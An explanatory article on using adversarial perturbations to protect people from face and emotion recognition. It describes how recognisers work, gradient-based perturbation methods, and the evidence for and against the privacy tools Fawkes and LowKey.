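# Adversarial perturbations as a privacy defence against recognition of faces and emotions

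## How machines recognise faces and emotions, and how a small change misleads them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image or sound, computed to make a machine-learning model produce the wrong output while a person notices little or nothing. Researchers first studied these changes as a way to attack models, but over the past decade some have turned them into a privacy tool. A person (the user) who does not want software to recognise their face or judge the mood in their voice alters the photo or recording before the software processes it. Whoever runs that software is the operator. The operator's software puts a file through several steps before passing it to a neural network, and those steps can matter as much as the network to whether a perturbation works.

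### From a photo to a name

A detector program searches the photo for faces and, for each one, estimates five points: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. Another program rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points sit as close as possible to fixed positions on a standard template, then crops a small square around them. This step, called alignment, removes differences unrelated to identity, such as head tilt and distance from the camera. If the detector finds no face, the process ends because the system has nothing to match.

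A neural network turns the cropped square into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the embeddings of other photos of the same person. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used way to train such a network, using crops of 112 by 112 pixels and embeddings of 512 numbers. During training, the network has an extra final layer with one direction for each person in the training data; the paper's own refined dataset had 5.8 million photos of 85,000 people. The method scales all embeddings and directions to a fixed length, so only the angle between them counts. It also adds 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the angle between a photo's embedding and the right person's direction before scoring the answer. To score well, the network therefore has to place photos of the same person closer together than it would need to just to identify them correctly. After training,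 the engineers remove the final layer. The remaining network can embed faces that were not in the training data, so an operator can add a stranger to the system from a single photo.

To compare two faces, the system computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If it exceeds a threshold, the system reports that the photos show the same person. The operator sets the threshold by comparing photos of different people and deciding what share of these pairs may wrongly match, which is called the false-accept rate. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) did this with 500 photos, which form 124,750 pairs, and set the rate at 1% for four recognition networks common in research. On aligned crops, the thresholds were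 0.179, 0.271, 0.288 and 0.467. A similarity of 0.179 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, so that network treats two photos as the same person unless their embeddings are nearly perpendicular. To avoid a match, a user therefore has to change their photo's embedding by a large angle.

To put a name to a face, the operator also has to compare its embedding with those of all the photos in a gallery of named people. A false-accept rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false matches in a gallery of a million people, so a large gallery needs a much stricter threshold, which makes it easier for the user to avoid a match. The operator can also drop the threshold and look through, say, the fifty closest faces, in which case the user has to stay off that list.

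A perturbation can fool a face recognition system in two ways. Dodging stops the system from matching the user's photo to the user, while impersonation makes it match the photo to another chosen person. Privacy depends on dodging, because a photo altered to match a stranger's face can still match the user's own.

### Reading an emotion

An emotion classifier has no gallery. It chooses from a fixed list of labels, typically anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. For a facial expression the early steps are usually much the same as above: find the face, crop it, feed it to a network. The last layer then gives one score z per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

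p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The label with the largest share is the answer. A user therefore needs only to push some wrong label above the right one.

A microphone turns speech into a digital signal, often 16,000 numbers a second, and most classifiers condense that signal first. One common condensed form is the spectrogram. Software cuts the sound into overlapping slices of perhaps 25 milliseconds and measures the energy at each frequency in each slice, which gives a picture with time along one side and frequency along the other. To produce another form, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), software groups the frequencies into bands that widen at higher frequencies, roughly as human hearing does, takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, and applies a cosine transform. Keeping only the first dozen or so results preserves the broad shape of the sound and discards fine detail.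 A network reads either form and gives class scores as before, so a perturbation has no effect if condensing the sound removes it.

People can take their time editing a photo to protect it, but a smart speaker picks up speech as it is spoken. Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023), in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, distinguished perturbations that software adds to the digital file from those that a loudspeaker plays into the room. Because perturbations played aloud have to survive echoes and the room's acoustics, Liu and colleagues regarded the software kind as only a limited threat to real devices. They counted over 3 billion voice assistants in use in 2019.

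### Why a tiny change can flip the answer

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make image classifiers fail with changes too small to see. They found these changes with a slow search, and the same altered image often fooled networks with a different design or different training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, whereas early guesses had blamed their extreme non-linearity.

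The argument needs only arithmetic. Take a linear model that multiplies each input value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has three values per pixel, so 37,632 inputs. Now change every value by the same small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change pushes the score the same way, and the total movement is

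ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_37,632|)

The limit on each change, ε, is called the budget. If ε is one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which nobody would notice, the score moves by 37,632 times the average size of a weight. A random pattern of plus and minus ones would move it far less, since most of its effects cancel. If the weights are all of similar size, the random pattern typically moves the score by about 194 (the square root of 37,632) times the size of one weight. This is why recognition still works on photos with ordinary camera noise but can fail under a perturbation of the same strength.

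Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range. That is a large change, and people can still read the digits only because they are practically black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, on an ordinary photograph by shifting pixels about one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

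The linear account has trouble as a full theory of deep networks. Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined together, and the account assumes that a photo and its altered copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found it false. The two lay on different pieces, and the network bent more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The sum above still explains how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one, but it does not explain why trained networks are so sensitive in those particular directions.

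### Computing the perturbation

A deep network has no single list of weights to read the signs from, but it has a gradient. For a given image, the same calculation that engineers use in training (backpropagation) tells them how much the model's error J would rise if each pixel grew slightly brighter. Goodfellow and colleagues took only the sign of each entry and made one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

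x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and x′ the altered copy. The one-step method relies on the gradient staying roughly the same over the whole distance, but often it doesn't. The iterative version takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step, it clips any pixel that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit (*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, 2018). Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a similar method that starts from a random point near the original (*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, 2025).

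For a face recogniser, the process changes the similarity between the altered photo's embedding and the user's own. Starting with a slight random change is useful here because an unaltered photo has similarity 1 with itself, the highest value possible, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction to move in. Comparing against a different photo of the user also avoids this problem.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier steps. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows its sign:

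g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇J(x_t, y) / ‖∇J(x_t, y)‖₁

x_(t+1) = x_t + α · sign(g_(t+1))

The factor μ sets how much of the past gradients to keep; at zero, the method becomes the plain iterative one. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the rest. Taking T steps of size α = ε/T keeps the total change within the budget ε. MI-FGSM is now a standard baseline in research on face protection because of its performance on models other than the one used to compute the perturbation.

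### Transfer between models, and from one file to the next

The user normally cannot see inside the operator's recogniser, which makes it a black-box model. In the strictest case, the user cannot even send it test images. The user therefore computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, which they can download and inspect, and relies on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to cause errors in another.

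Dong and colleagues measured how far that goes for general image classifiers. They computed perturbations on a network called Inception v3 and counted how often other networks misread the images, in per cent:

| Method | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, trained to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
| Iterative FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
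| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

Repeating the step produces a perturbation that always fools the surrogate but fools other models less often. Dong and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. They argued that the plain iterative method fits the perturbation to quirks of the surrogate, and that adding momentum helps avoid this. Even so, their method with momentum, MI-FGSM, fooled the unseen networks less than half the time, and it rarely fooled the one that had perturbed images in its training data. An operator who expects perturbations can also add perturbed images to a system's training data.

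Perturbations transfer between models because models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar boundaries between classes. A change that moves an image across one model's boundary therefore tends to move it across another's. Goodfellow and colleagues found some evidence for this when they used a neural network to compute perturbed digits and tested them on a much simpler linear classifier. On digits that both models got wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the network 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing among the nine wrong digits. A third kind of model, which responds only to images close to a learned centre, matched the network 54.3% of the time. They did not claim that linearity explains every shared mistake, and these were small models tested on handwritten digits.

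A perturbation is more likely to transfer to an unseen network if it is computed against several surrogates at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the raw class scores of several networks and computed one perturbation against the average, reasoning that a direction that fools all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one. Researchers working on face protection usually test transfer in a similar way, optimising the perturbation on three recognition networks and measuring its success on a fourth.

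A perturbation computed for one file sometimes also works on another, because the direction of the change matters more than the exact starting point. A universal perturbation is computed once and works on many images or utterances, including new ones. Live speech practically requires one, because nobody can tailor a masking sound to a sentence before hearing it. Because the same pattern has to work on every input, it generally needs a larger budget than a pattern tailored to a single file.

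### What protection has to achieve

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, put the user's task into two conditions. Write x for the original file and x̃ for the version the user releases. Let F be the operator's recogniser and y the answer it exists to produce, such as the user's name. Let g be anything the operator does to the file beforehand. Then the user needs

d(x, x̃) ≤ ε, and F(g(x̃)) ≠ y

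The left condition keeps the file useful to people. For photos, the distance d is often the largest change to any one pixel value, and a common limit in face research is 16 out of 255. This measure is convenient but doesn't closely match what people see, since a change of 16 is visible on a smooth cheek but not in hair. For sound, d might be the loudness of the added noise relative to the speech.

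The right-hand condition is the harder one to meet because it depends on g, the processing applied to a picture before recognition. Photo sites routinely compress and resize pictures. An operator who suspects protection can also purify the file, which means processing it to remove the perturbation. Nobody can test every possible g, so any claim of protection covers only the treatments that somebody tried. Zhang and colleagues sort the evidence by how demanding those treatments are: no processing, routine processing, or countermeasures aimed at the protection. They found that most protections had been tested mainly against operators who adapt little or not at all.

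Using perturbations for privacy reverses the usual roles. In security research, the person who adds the perturbation is the attacker and the model's owner is the defender. Here, the person who adds it is defending themselves and wants the model to fail. The mathematics stays the same, but the order of moves changes. An attacker can often keep trying until something works. A user has to commit when the photo goes online and cannot change the copies afterwards, while the operator can buy a newer recogniser or train one on protected photos years later. Zhang and colleagues say that robustness against informed operators is "where protection claims most often collapse".

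When perturbations are used for privacy, different tests become hard. People defending a model treat an attack with full access to it as the severe case, but a test that assumes full access is easy for a user, who will rarely have it. Zhang and colleagues are optimistic about the approach in the long run, since a decade of new designs has not removed the weakness from neural networks. This does not guarantee that a particular file will stay protected, because next year's model may read it correctly even if a new perturbation would fool that model just as easily.

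### Where the altered file enters

A recogniser takes in files at three points, and protection at one does little for the others.

Some operators train a model on photos of the people they want to recognise. If a user has altered those photos, the model may learn the wrong features for the user's face and then fail to recognise the user in an unaltered photo taken later. Fawkes, a program for altering photos before posting them, is designed to cause this failure. It works only if altered photos make up a good part of the operator's collection of photos of the user, and the operator chooses when to train and which photos to use.

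Other operators add photos to the gallery without changing the model. For this case, LowKey, another tool for photos on the web, aims to give the stored photos embeddings far from those of any clean picture the operator might search with. One unprotected photo can defeat this defence, since a single match is enough. If each of 20 stored photos independently had a 90% chance of escaping a match, all 20 would escape only about 12% of the time. Real failures are not independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but a success rate per photo overstates how well a person is protected.

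Finally, the user can target the new photo or sound that the operator wants to recognise. The stored photos may all be clean, so the user has to alter this input itself. Users can do this to a picture before they upload it. DARE-GP does it to speech, by playing a sound near a smart speaker to hide the emotion in what is said. When the operator owns the camera, the user has no file to alter and can only change what the camera films.

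The best-documented operators today are public authorities and the companies that supply them. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page describes cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist, and checks in which an officer takes a person's picture. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people walked past such cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force planned to put cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Two English councils, North Tyneside and Preston, each run more than 100 cameras with face recognition, according to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026), and sellers also market such cameras as able to detect "aggressive behaviour". In the United States, Immigration and Customs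 Enforcement plans to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status from a face, according to Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*. The person in front of the camera does not handle the new photo in any of these cases. Altered web photos could matter most to Clearview AI, because it built its gallery by collecting pictures from the internet. Its clients include foreign police, and in October 2026 it was fighting a £7.5 million British fine in the Court of Appeal, according to Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026). Clearview argued that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

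## Fawkes and LowKey: altering photos before they are posted

Clearview copied its gallery from public web pages, so people can spoil such a company's collection by adding a perturbation to each photo before they post it. In the summer of 2020, a group at the University of Chicago released a free program for this, called Fawkes. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) reported complete protection against face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) then tested Fawkes on the Microsoft and Amazon services with a far larger gallery, and both still recognised most Fawkes users. *LowKey* also introduced its own tool of the same name, which was released as a website.

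Both tools alter the photos that a face recognition operator stores, but not the later photo the operator tries to identify, which may come from a street camera. Fawkes is designed for operators who train a model on the stored photos, while LowKey is designed for operators who only compare new faces with them.

### How Fawkes misleads a model in training

An operator who trains on people's photos rarely trains a network from scratch. It takes less computation to start with a network that already turns faces into embeddings, add a final layer with one output per person, and train only that layer. The new layer in effect divides the embedding space into regions and labels each one with a person's name.

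Suppose every photo of Alice the operator has collected carries a perturbation (Shan and colleagues call it a cloak) that moves its embedding to a distant part of the space. The layer then assigns Alice's name to that region. The operator notices nothing wrong, because the model recognises the stored photos of Alice correctly. When a camera later films her real face, its embedding falls where it would have without the cloaks, but the layer now assigns that region to somebody else in the system, so the model returns that person's name.

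The plan therefore needs other people in the system whose embeddings lie near Alice's real ones. Shan and colleagues tested this by training models on photos of very few people. A model trained on two people misidentified 68% of the user's clean photos, and this rose to over 99% with more than six people.

To compute a cloak, the user needs a surrogate model Φ that turns a photo x into an embedding. Ideally the perturbation δ would move the embedding as far as possible while the visible change stays under a limit ρ:

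maximise Dist(Φ(x), Φ(x + δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ

In practice Fawkes gives each photo a destination. The program picks some people at random from a public collection of faces and averages the embeddings of each one's photos. For each candidate, it measures the distance from that average to the nearest of the user's photos, and it chooses the candidate for whom this distance is largest. In the paper's example, the actress Gwyneth Paltrow gets the actor Patrick Dempsey as her target. The program then pairs each photo of the user with a photo x_T of the target and solves

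minimise Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)) + λ · max(DSSIM − ρ, 0)

DSSIM measures how different two pictures look, based on local patterns of brightness and contrast, and is zero for identical pictures. The second term is zero while the change stays within the limit and grows once the change exceeds it, at a rate set by λ. The program takes 1,000 small steps towards the solution.

Having a target speeds up the search. It also keeps the cloaked photos out of extreme parts of the space, where an operator could spot them as outliers. The target does not have to be in the operator's system, since the cloak only needs to link Alice's name to the wrong part of the space. Each photo gets a different pattern, which makes the cloaks harder to find and remove.

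### The tests behind the 100% figure

Shan and colleagues trained four recognition networks, using two collections of faces and two network designs, so that the user and the operator could have different networks. When both had the same one, the operator's system misidentified every unaltered photo of the user once the limit on visible change to the altered photos, measured by DSSIM, passed 0.005. They settled on a limit of 0.007, a change they described as barely detectable in a full-size colour photo.

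The cloaks transferred badly when the user and the operator had different networks. A cloak that moved a photo's embedding most of the way to the target in one network moved it only slightly in another. Shan and colleagues fixed this by training the user's network for ten more rounds on perturbed faces, which hardened it so that small changes had less effect. A perturbation that still works on a hardened network tends to alter features that other face networks also use. In all 32 combinations of user network, operator network and test collection that they tried, the operator's system then gave the wrong name to at least 95% of the user's clean photos. Protection was complete when the operator trained a network from scratch on data that included the cloaked photos.

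The Fawkes paper also tested ways to undo the cloaks. Blurring the photos left protection above 98% and reduced the operator's accuracy on other people by up to 18%. JPEG compression reduced protection, but it harmed ordinary recognition more. Training the operator's network on perturbed faces worked better. Protection fell to 64% when that network had 20 rounds of this training and the user's had three. The user could restore 100% protection by raising the DSSIM limit above 0.01, but this made the cloak more visible.

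To test the commercial services, Shan and colleagues used 82 photos of one of the paper's co-authors. They uploaded 50 under the person's name and then asked each service to identify the other 32, which were uncloaked. The table gives the percentage of those 32 that each service failed to identify.

| Service | No cloak | Cloak from an ordinary network | Cloak from a hardened network |
|---|---|---|---|
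| Microsoft Azure Face | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0 | 34 | 100 |
| Face++ | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The well-known 100% figure, in the last column, depends on the hardened network, without which the cloaks did nothing against Face++. It is also based on only one person and 32 photos. Even if those photos were independent trials, zero recognitions in 32 attempts would be compatible with a true recognition rate of up to about 9%. Amazon's service scores the similarity between the new photo and each stored one and reports a match above a threshold, without training on the uploaded photos. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed cloaks for this kind of matching, but they expected them to work because a cloaked photo's embedding lies far from a clean one's.

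### LowKey: when the operator only compares faces

Cherepanova and colleagues argued that the best systems train nothing on the stored photos and only look for the closest match in the gallery. Altered photos then can't cause a model to learn the wrong region for the user. To protect the user, each stored photo has to be far enough from the user's clean photos that strangers' photos are closer to them.

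LowKey has no target face. It moves each photo away from its own original. Leaving out scaling factors that do not depend on the perturbation, it looks for the altered photo x′ that maximises

Σ_i [ ‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(x′))‖² + ‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

The sum runs over four surrogate models f_i because the user does not know which model the operator uses. The surrogates pair each of two 152-layer network designs with each of two training methods, ArcFace and the similar CosFace. When perturbations were computed on a single 50-layer model, a 50-layer network of the other design, trained with the other method, still ranked the right person among its 50 closest matches in 46.4% of searches. With the four surrogates, that fell to 4.2%.

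A stands for the steps of finding the face, aligning it and shrinking it to 112 by 112 pixels. Commercial services process every upload in a similar way, which may remove the effect of a perturbation that works only on an already cropped face. LowKey therefore includes these steps when it calculates the perturbation. The resizing and alignment are differentiable, meaning that the program can trace how changing any pixel of the original photo would affect the final embedding, so it can alter a photo of any size or shape directly.

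G is a slight blur. The second distance pushes the altered photo's embedding away from the original's even after blurring, so the perturbation cannot consist only of fine detail that a blur would remove. The blurred copy also already differs from the original, so the search has an initial direction and needs no random start. Cherepanova and colleagues tested the method against an operator who blurs photos before matching. The networks put the right person first in 13% to 23% of searches without the blur term, and in at most 1% with it.

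The last term, LPIPS, is a perceptual-similarity score that compares two pictures by the responses they produce inside a general image classifier. These responses match human judgement better than pixel differences do. LowKey subtracts the score, with a weight α of 0.05, instead of imposing a limit as Fawkes does. The program takes 50 steps along the sign of the gradient, and some photos end up more visibly altered than others.

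### LowKey's results, and Fawkes on the same test

Cherepanova and colleagues used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 100,000 photos of 530 people, and added a million photos of strangers. They chose 100 people from FaceScrub and left a tenth of each person's photos unaltered to use as search photos. They altered the rest of those people's photos and put them in the gallery of stored photos. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the closest stored photo shows the right person, and rank-50 accuracy is the share in which at least one of the 50 closest does.

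On eight research networks, LowKey cut rank-1 accuracy from about 96% to at most 0.6%, and rank-50 accuracy from about 97% to between 0.6% and 5.5%. Four of the eight were LowKey's own surrogates. On the other four, rank-50 accuracy was still only 2.4% to 4.2%, but all eight networks were trained on the same collection of five million photos, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer. On UMDFaces, another collection, rank-50 accuracy rose to between 4.5% and 15.1%. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the rise to the much smaller gallery, which has fewer other people who could rank above the user.

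The commercial services were a harder test because nobody outside the companies knew how they worked. The figures are the percentage of searches in which the service found the right person.

| Photos in the gallery | Amazon, rank 1 | Amazon, rank 50 | Microsoft, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7 | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| Fawkes, highest setting | 77.5 | 94.9 | 74.2 |
| LowKey | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

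The Microsoft test left out the million strangers because that service accepts only named people. Saving LowKey's output as JPEG files raised Amazon's rank-50 accuracy to only 3.8% and Microsoft's accuracy to only 0.2%.

Fawkes affected the closest match but had almost no effect on the list of 50, where Amazon found Fawkes users nearly as often as people with no protection. The research networks showed the same pattern, with rank-1 accuracy between 71% and 78% for Fawkes and rank-50 accuracy about the same as for clean photos. The cloaks moved the embeddings far enough for a stranger to rank first, but hardly ever far enough to take the user off the list.

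In its own tests, LowKey gave much weaker protection to full-size photos, the kind people usually post. When Cherepanova and colleagues used full-size pictures of ten people, Amazon ranked the right person first in 11% of searches and among the top 50 in 32.5%. Microsoft recognised nobody. Protection is harder at this size because the services' own detection, alignment and shrinking change a large photo more than a small one. Stopping after ten steps instead of 50 gave better-looking pictures but almost no protection from Amazon, whose top 50 matches then included the right person 94.5% of the time.

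These ten people had about 17 gallery photos each. With only five each, Amazon's rank-50 accuracy fell from 32.5% to 11%. That is almost exactly what one would expect if each stored photo had an independent chance of about 2.3% of identifying the person in a search. Cherepanova and colleagues suggested that users change their profile picture less often. Accuracy also fell, to 19%, when the search photos were small, like those from a low-resolution security camera.

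### The dispute over Fawkes

Cherepanova and colleagues thought the tests of Fawkes had been too easy. Their plainest objection was that the gallery in the commercial tests held only 50 images, all of one person. With nobody else in the gallery, a failure to identify the co-author meant only that the service found no sufficiently close match. Fawkes is supposed to make the service match a person to a stranger, and these tests could not show that. In the larger gallery, which included many strangers, the services still mostly identified people correctly.

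Cherepanova and colleagues also objected that Fawkes assumes an operator who trains on each person's photos. *SoK*, a 2021 survey by Wenger, Shan and colleagues, including four of Fawkes' creators, gives a similar description. It says that Fawkes is designed for a shallow classification layer and LowKey for nearest-neighbour matching, and that every tool of this type, including LowKey, assumes some knowledge of the operator's system. The objection cannot explain the whole difference between the two tools. Cherepanova and colleagues themselves report that Microsoft's service updated its model on uploaded photos, which should have favoured Fawkes, but the service still recognised Fawkes users in 74.2% of searches for them.

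Another complaint was that Shan and colleagues had mostly tested on ordinary image classifiers, whereas commercial systems use training methods made for faces. Fawkes' developers later switched to ArcFace models as surrogates, according to the release notes in Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023). The notes also list a random choice among models for each cloak, and adjustments to strengthen protection and reduce visible change. Cherepanova and colleagues tested Fawkes with the code they had, so their results do not establish how well version 1.0 would have done on the same gallery. However, the new surrogates bring Fawkes closer to LowKey's way of computing a perturbation, which suggests that the developers saw the old ones as a weakness.

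They also complained that ordinary people would not use a program distributed as code. That was true of the first release, but the Chicago group soon offered Fawkes as software for Mac and PC, according to the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*. Fawkes runs on the user's own computer, while LowKey's users have to trust a server with their unprotected photos. The server takes about 30 seconds to process each photo and then deletes it, according to the LowKey website.

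### What the alterations look like

Shan and colleagues described their cloaks as imperceptible, but the journalist Kashmir Hill could see the changes in family photos that the team cloaked at her request. In *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition* (Hill, 2020), she reports that she looked "ghoulish", her three-year-old daughter seemed to have facial hair, and her husband appeared to have a black eye.

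The team gave Hill two explanations for the distortions. First, the program picks a target as unlike the user as possible, often someone of the opposite sex. "Women get mustaches, and guys get extra eyelashes or eye shadow," said Ben Zhao, one of the professors behind Fawkes. Second, Shan had set the cloaks to maximum strength because Hill wanted to see whether Facebook would recognise her in a single cloaked photo, which is not what Fawkes is for. Facebook tagged her in the original but did not recognise her in the cloaked copy. After the story appeared, the team updated the software to prevent such distortions, which it blamed partly on outlier photos in a public dataset, the University of Chicago reported.

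Cherepanova and colleagues cited Hill's experience as evidence against Fawkes, and said that the code had also produced visible changes when they used it. They acknowledged that LowKey's changes were noticeable too. Fawkes tended to add moustaches or lines on the nose, while LowKey changed the texture of the skin and added spots. They had run Fawkes at its highest setting, which gives the most protection but also the most visible changes. LowKey's results on large photos also varied a good deal between faces, with a picture of Tom Hanks among the best and one of Tina Fey among the worst.

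LowKey gave much less protection when its changes were made less visible. When Cherepanova and colleagues raised the weight on perceptual similarity from 0.05 to 0.08, Amazon's rank-50 accuracy rose from 2.4% to 17.2% and Microsoft's accuracy from 0.1% to 5.5%. They suspected that fooling a state-of-the-art recogniser requires visible changes. Wenger and colleagues, whose group developed Fawkes, similarly wrote that the trade-off between visibility and protection "seems inevitable". It is less clear how much visible change people will accept. Wenger and colleagues knew of only one study of what users of such tools prefer.

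The claim that people "notice little or nothing" therefore holds only for weaker settings of either tool. The strongest protection makes a face look retouched or slightly unwell.

### Photos that are already online

Most adults who might want these tools already have clean photos on the web, some posted by other people. Shan and colleagues measured how clean photos affect Fawkes by mixing them into the operator's training data. Once more than 15% of the user's photos were clean, protection fell below 39%. A person with 100 clean photos online would have to post about 570 cloaked ones to bring the clean share down to 15%.

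Fawkes' creators were more encouraging in public. Shan told the University of Chicago that the tool still works as long as cloaked photos outnumber clean ones, and advised people with many photos online to post more, all cloaked. A bare majority is far below 85%, and the group's own measurements do not support the claim that it is enough.

The same weakness was behind an argument with Clearview. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told Hill that he had tried a version of her Facebook test on his company's app and that the cloaks did not interfere. He said that with billions of unaltered photos online it was almost certainly too late for such a tool, and that Clearview could even use cloaked photos to improve its system. Zhao replied that training on cloaked photos would corrupt the model, since the company could not tell which ones were cloaked, and that other people's photos do not affect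 whether one person's cloaks work. He was right about other people's photos, but the cloaks' success depends on how many clean photos of the same person Clearview already holds. His only answer to that was that cloaked photos would outnumber them in time. Ton-That's test showed little about Fawkes' main claim, because he looked up a cloaked photo in a gallery of clean ones, and Fawkes is meant to work when a clean photo is looked up in a gallery of cloaked ones.

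According to *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, a 2021 magazine story, Fawkes will not sabotage systems already trained on a person's unprotected photos, though Wenger thought LowKey might address this. LowKey does work on networks that have already been trained, but in its tests every gallery photo of a protected person was perturbed. A single clean photo would still have matched, so unprotected photos remain a problem for LowKey too.

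Shan and colleagues' own remedy was a second account, which the user fills with pictures of some other face, perhaps a computer-generated one. The user perturbs these pictures so that their embeddings are close to those of the user's real face. The operator's model then associates two names with the same region of the embedding space. With the second account, protection stayed above 87% as long as clean photos made up less than 31% of the user's photos that the operator had. That figure assumes that the user knows which network the operator has. When the user had to allow for four possible networks, protection averaged a little over 65%.

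Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) proposed a community scheme in *FoggySight*. They found that a person with clean photos in the gallery gains little by altering new ones in an arbitrary direction, since the clean ones still match. In their scheme, volunteers called protectors perturb photos of themselves until the embeddings lie near those of the person who needs protection, and then post the photos. A search for that person returns many photos of protectors, ranked above the clean photos.

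The calculation is close to the one in Fawkes, but it limits the change to each pixel instead of using DSSIM. The main choice is what to aim at. When all the protectors aimed at the same photo of the person, the closest match was still the right person 80% to 90% of the time, because a new photo's embedding is rarely close to that photo's. Aiming at randomly chosen photos of the person reduced this to about 20%. Aiming at the average of the person's embeddings needed the fewest decoys to reduce the share of true matches in a longer list.

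Protectors needed two to four decoys for each clean photo when they had access to the operator's model. Without access, Evtimov and colleagues needed 36 decoys for each clean photo to get Microsoft's service below 10% recognition, and a pixel limit more than 12 times as high as the one that was enough with access. Somebody with 50 clean photos in the gallery would need 1,800 decoys. Their experiments covered only 19 people. They described the aim as plausible deniability, meaning that an investigator gets many names and cannot tell which is right, and they advised anyone who must not be found at all to stay out of the gallery. A protector who supplies too many of one person's decoys may be mistaken for that person, so the work has to be spread over many people. The scheme therefore depends on wide adoption, unlike LowKey.

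### How many people used them

Fawkes spread quickly for a research program. Hill reported more than 50,000 downloads in early August 2020, and the University of Chicago gave a figure of nearly 100,000 as of 3 August. Downloads had passed 500,000 by April 2021 and 840,000 by early May 2022, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), and the researchers have not updated the count since.

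Download counts don't show how many people used the program or how many photos they cloaked. Given the 15% result, somebody who tried it on a few selfies got very little from it. Zhao hoped that a large platform would cloak everyone's photos before showing them to the public. A Facebook spokesman told Hill that the company had a team looking into this kind of technology, and Shan was an intern on that team at the time.

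The Chicago group last updated Fawkes in May 2022, though BGR noted that people could still download it in early 2026. By then, newer recognisers had defeated both Fawkes and LowKey.

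## Do protected photos stay protected? The 2021 test and what followed

In 2021, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues from Stanford University, Oregon State University and Google tested Fawkes and LowKey against operators who could respond to them. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, they concluded that both tools had already failed and that no tool of this kind can protect people's privacy. (Data poisoning means altering data that someone else will use to train a model, so that the model learns something false.) Their experiments support the conclusion about the two tools, but the wider claim rests mostly on the argument that operators can adapt after the photos have been altered.

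### Why the operator moves last

A user cannot change a photo once the operator has copied it. The perturbation therefore has to fool every recogniser the operator might use for as long as the photo still looks like the user.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game with many rounds. In each round the user posts new photos, altered with the best tool available, and the operator saves them. Suppose that in the fifth round the operator obtains a model that can recognise faces despite the first round's tool. The operator can then build its gallery from first-round photos alone. Better tools in later rounds do not help the user, so this is not an arms race in which each side can respond to the other.

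The argument depends on the operator keeping the photos, which is a safe assumption unless a court or regulator forces it to delete them. It also depends on old photos staying useful. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise that person at 30. Children's faces change faster, so their photos probably stay useful for less time.

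The operator also has to be able to study the tool without the user being able to study the operator's model. This was true of Fawkes and LowKey, since anyone could run them on their own photos, and users never learned whether they had fooled a particular operator. A tool could add secret randomness to each person's perturbations so that an operator could not learn to undo them by running the tool. Existing tools did not manage this, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call it an open problem. Such randomness would not help against an operator who waits for a better model.

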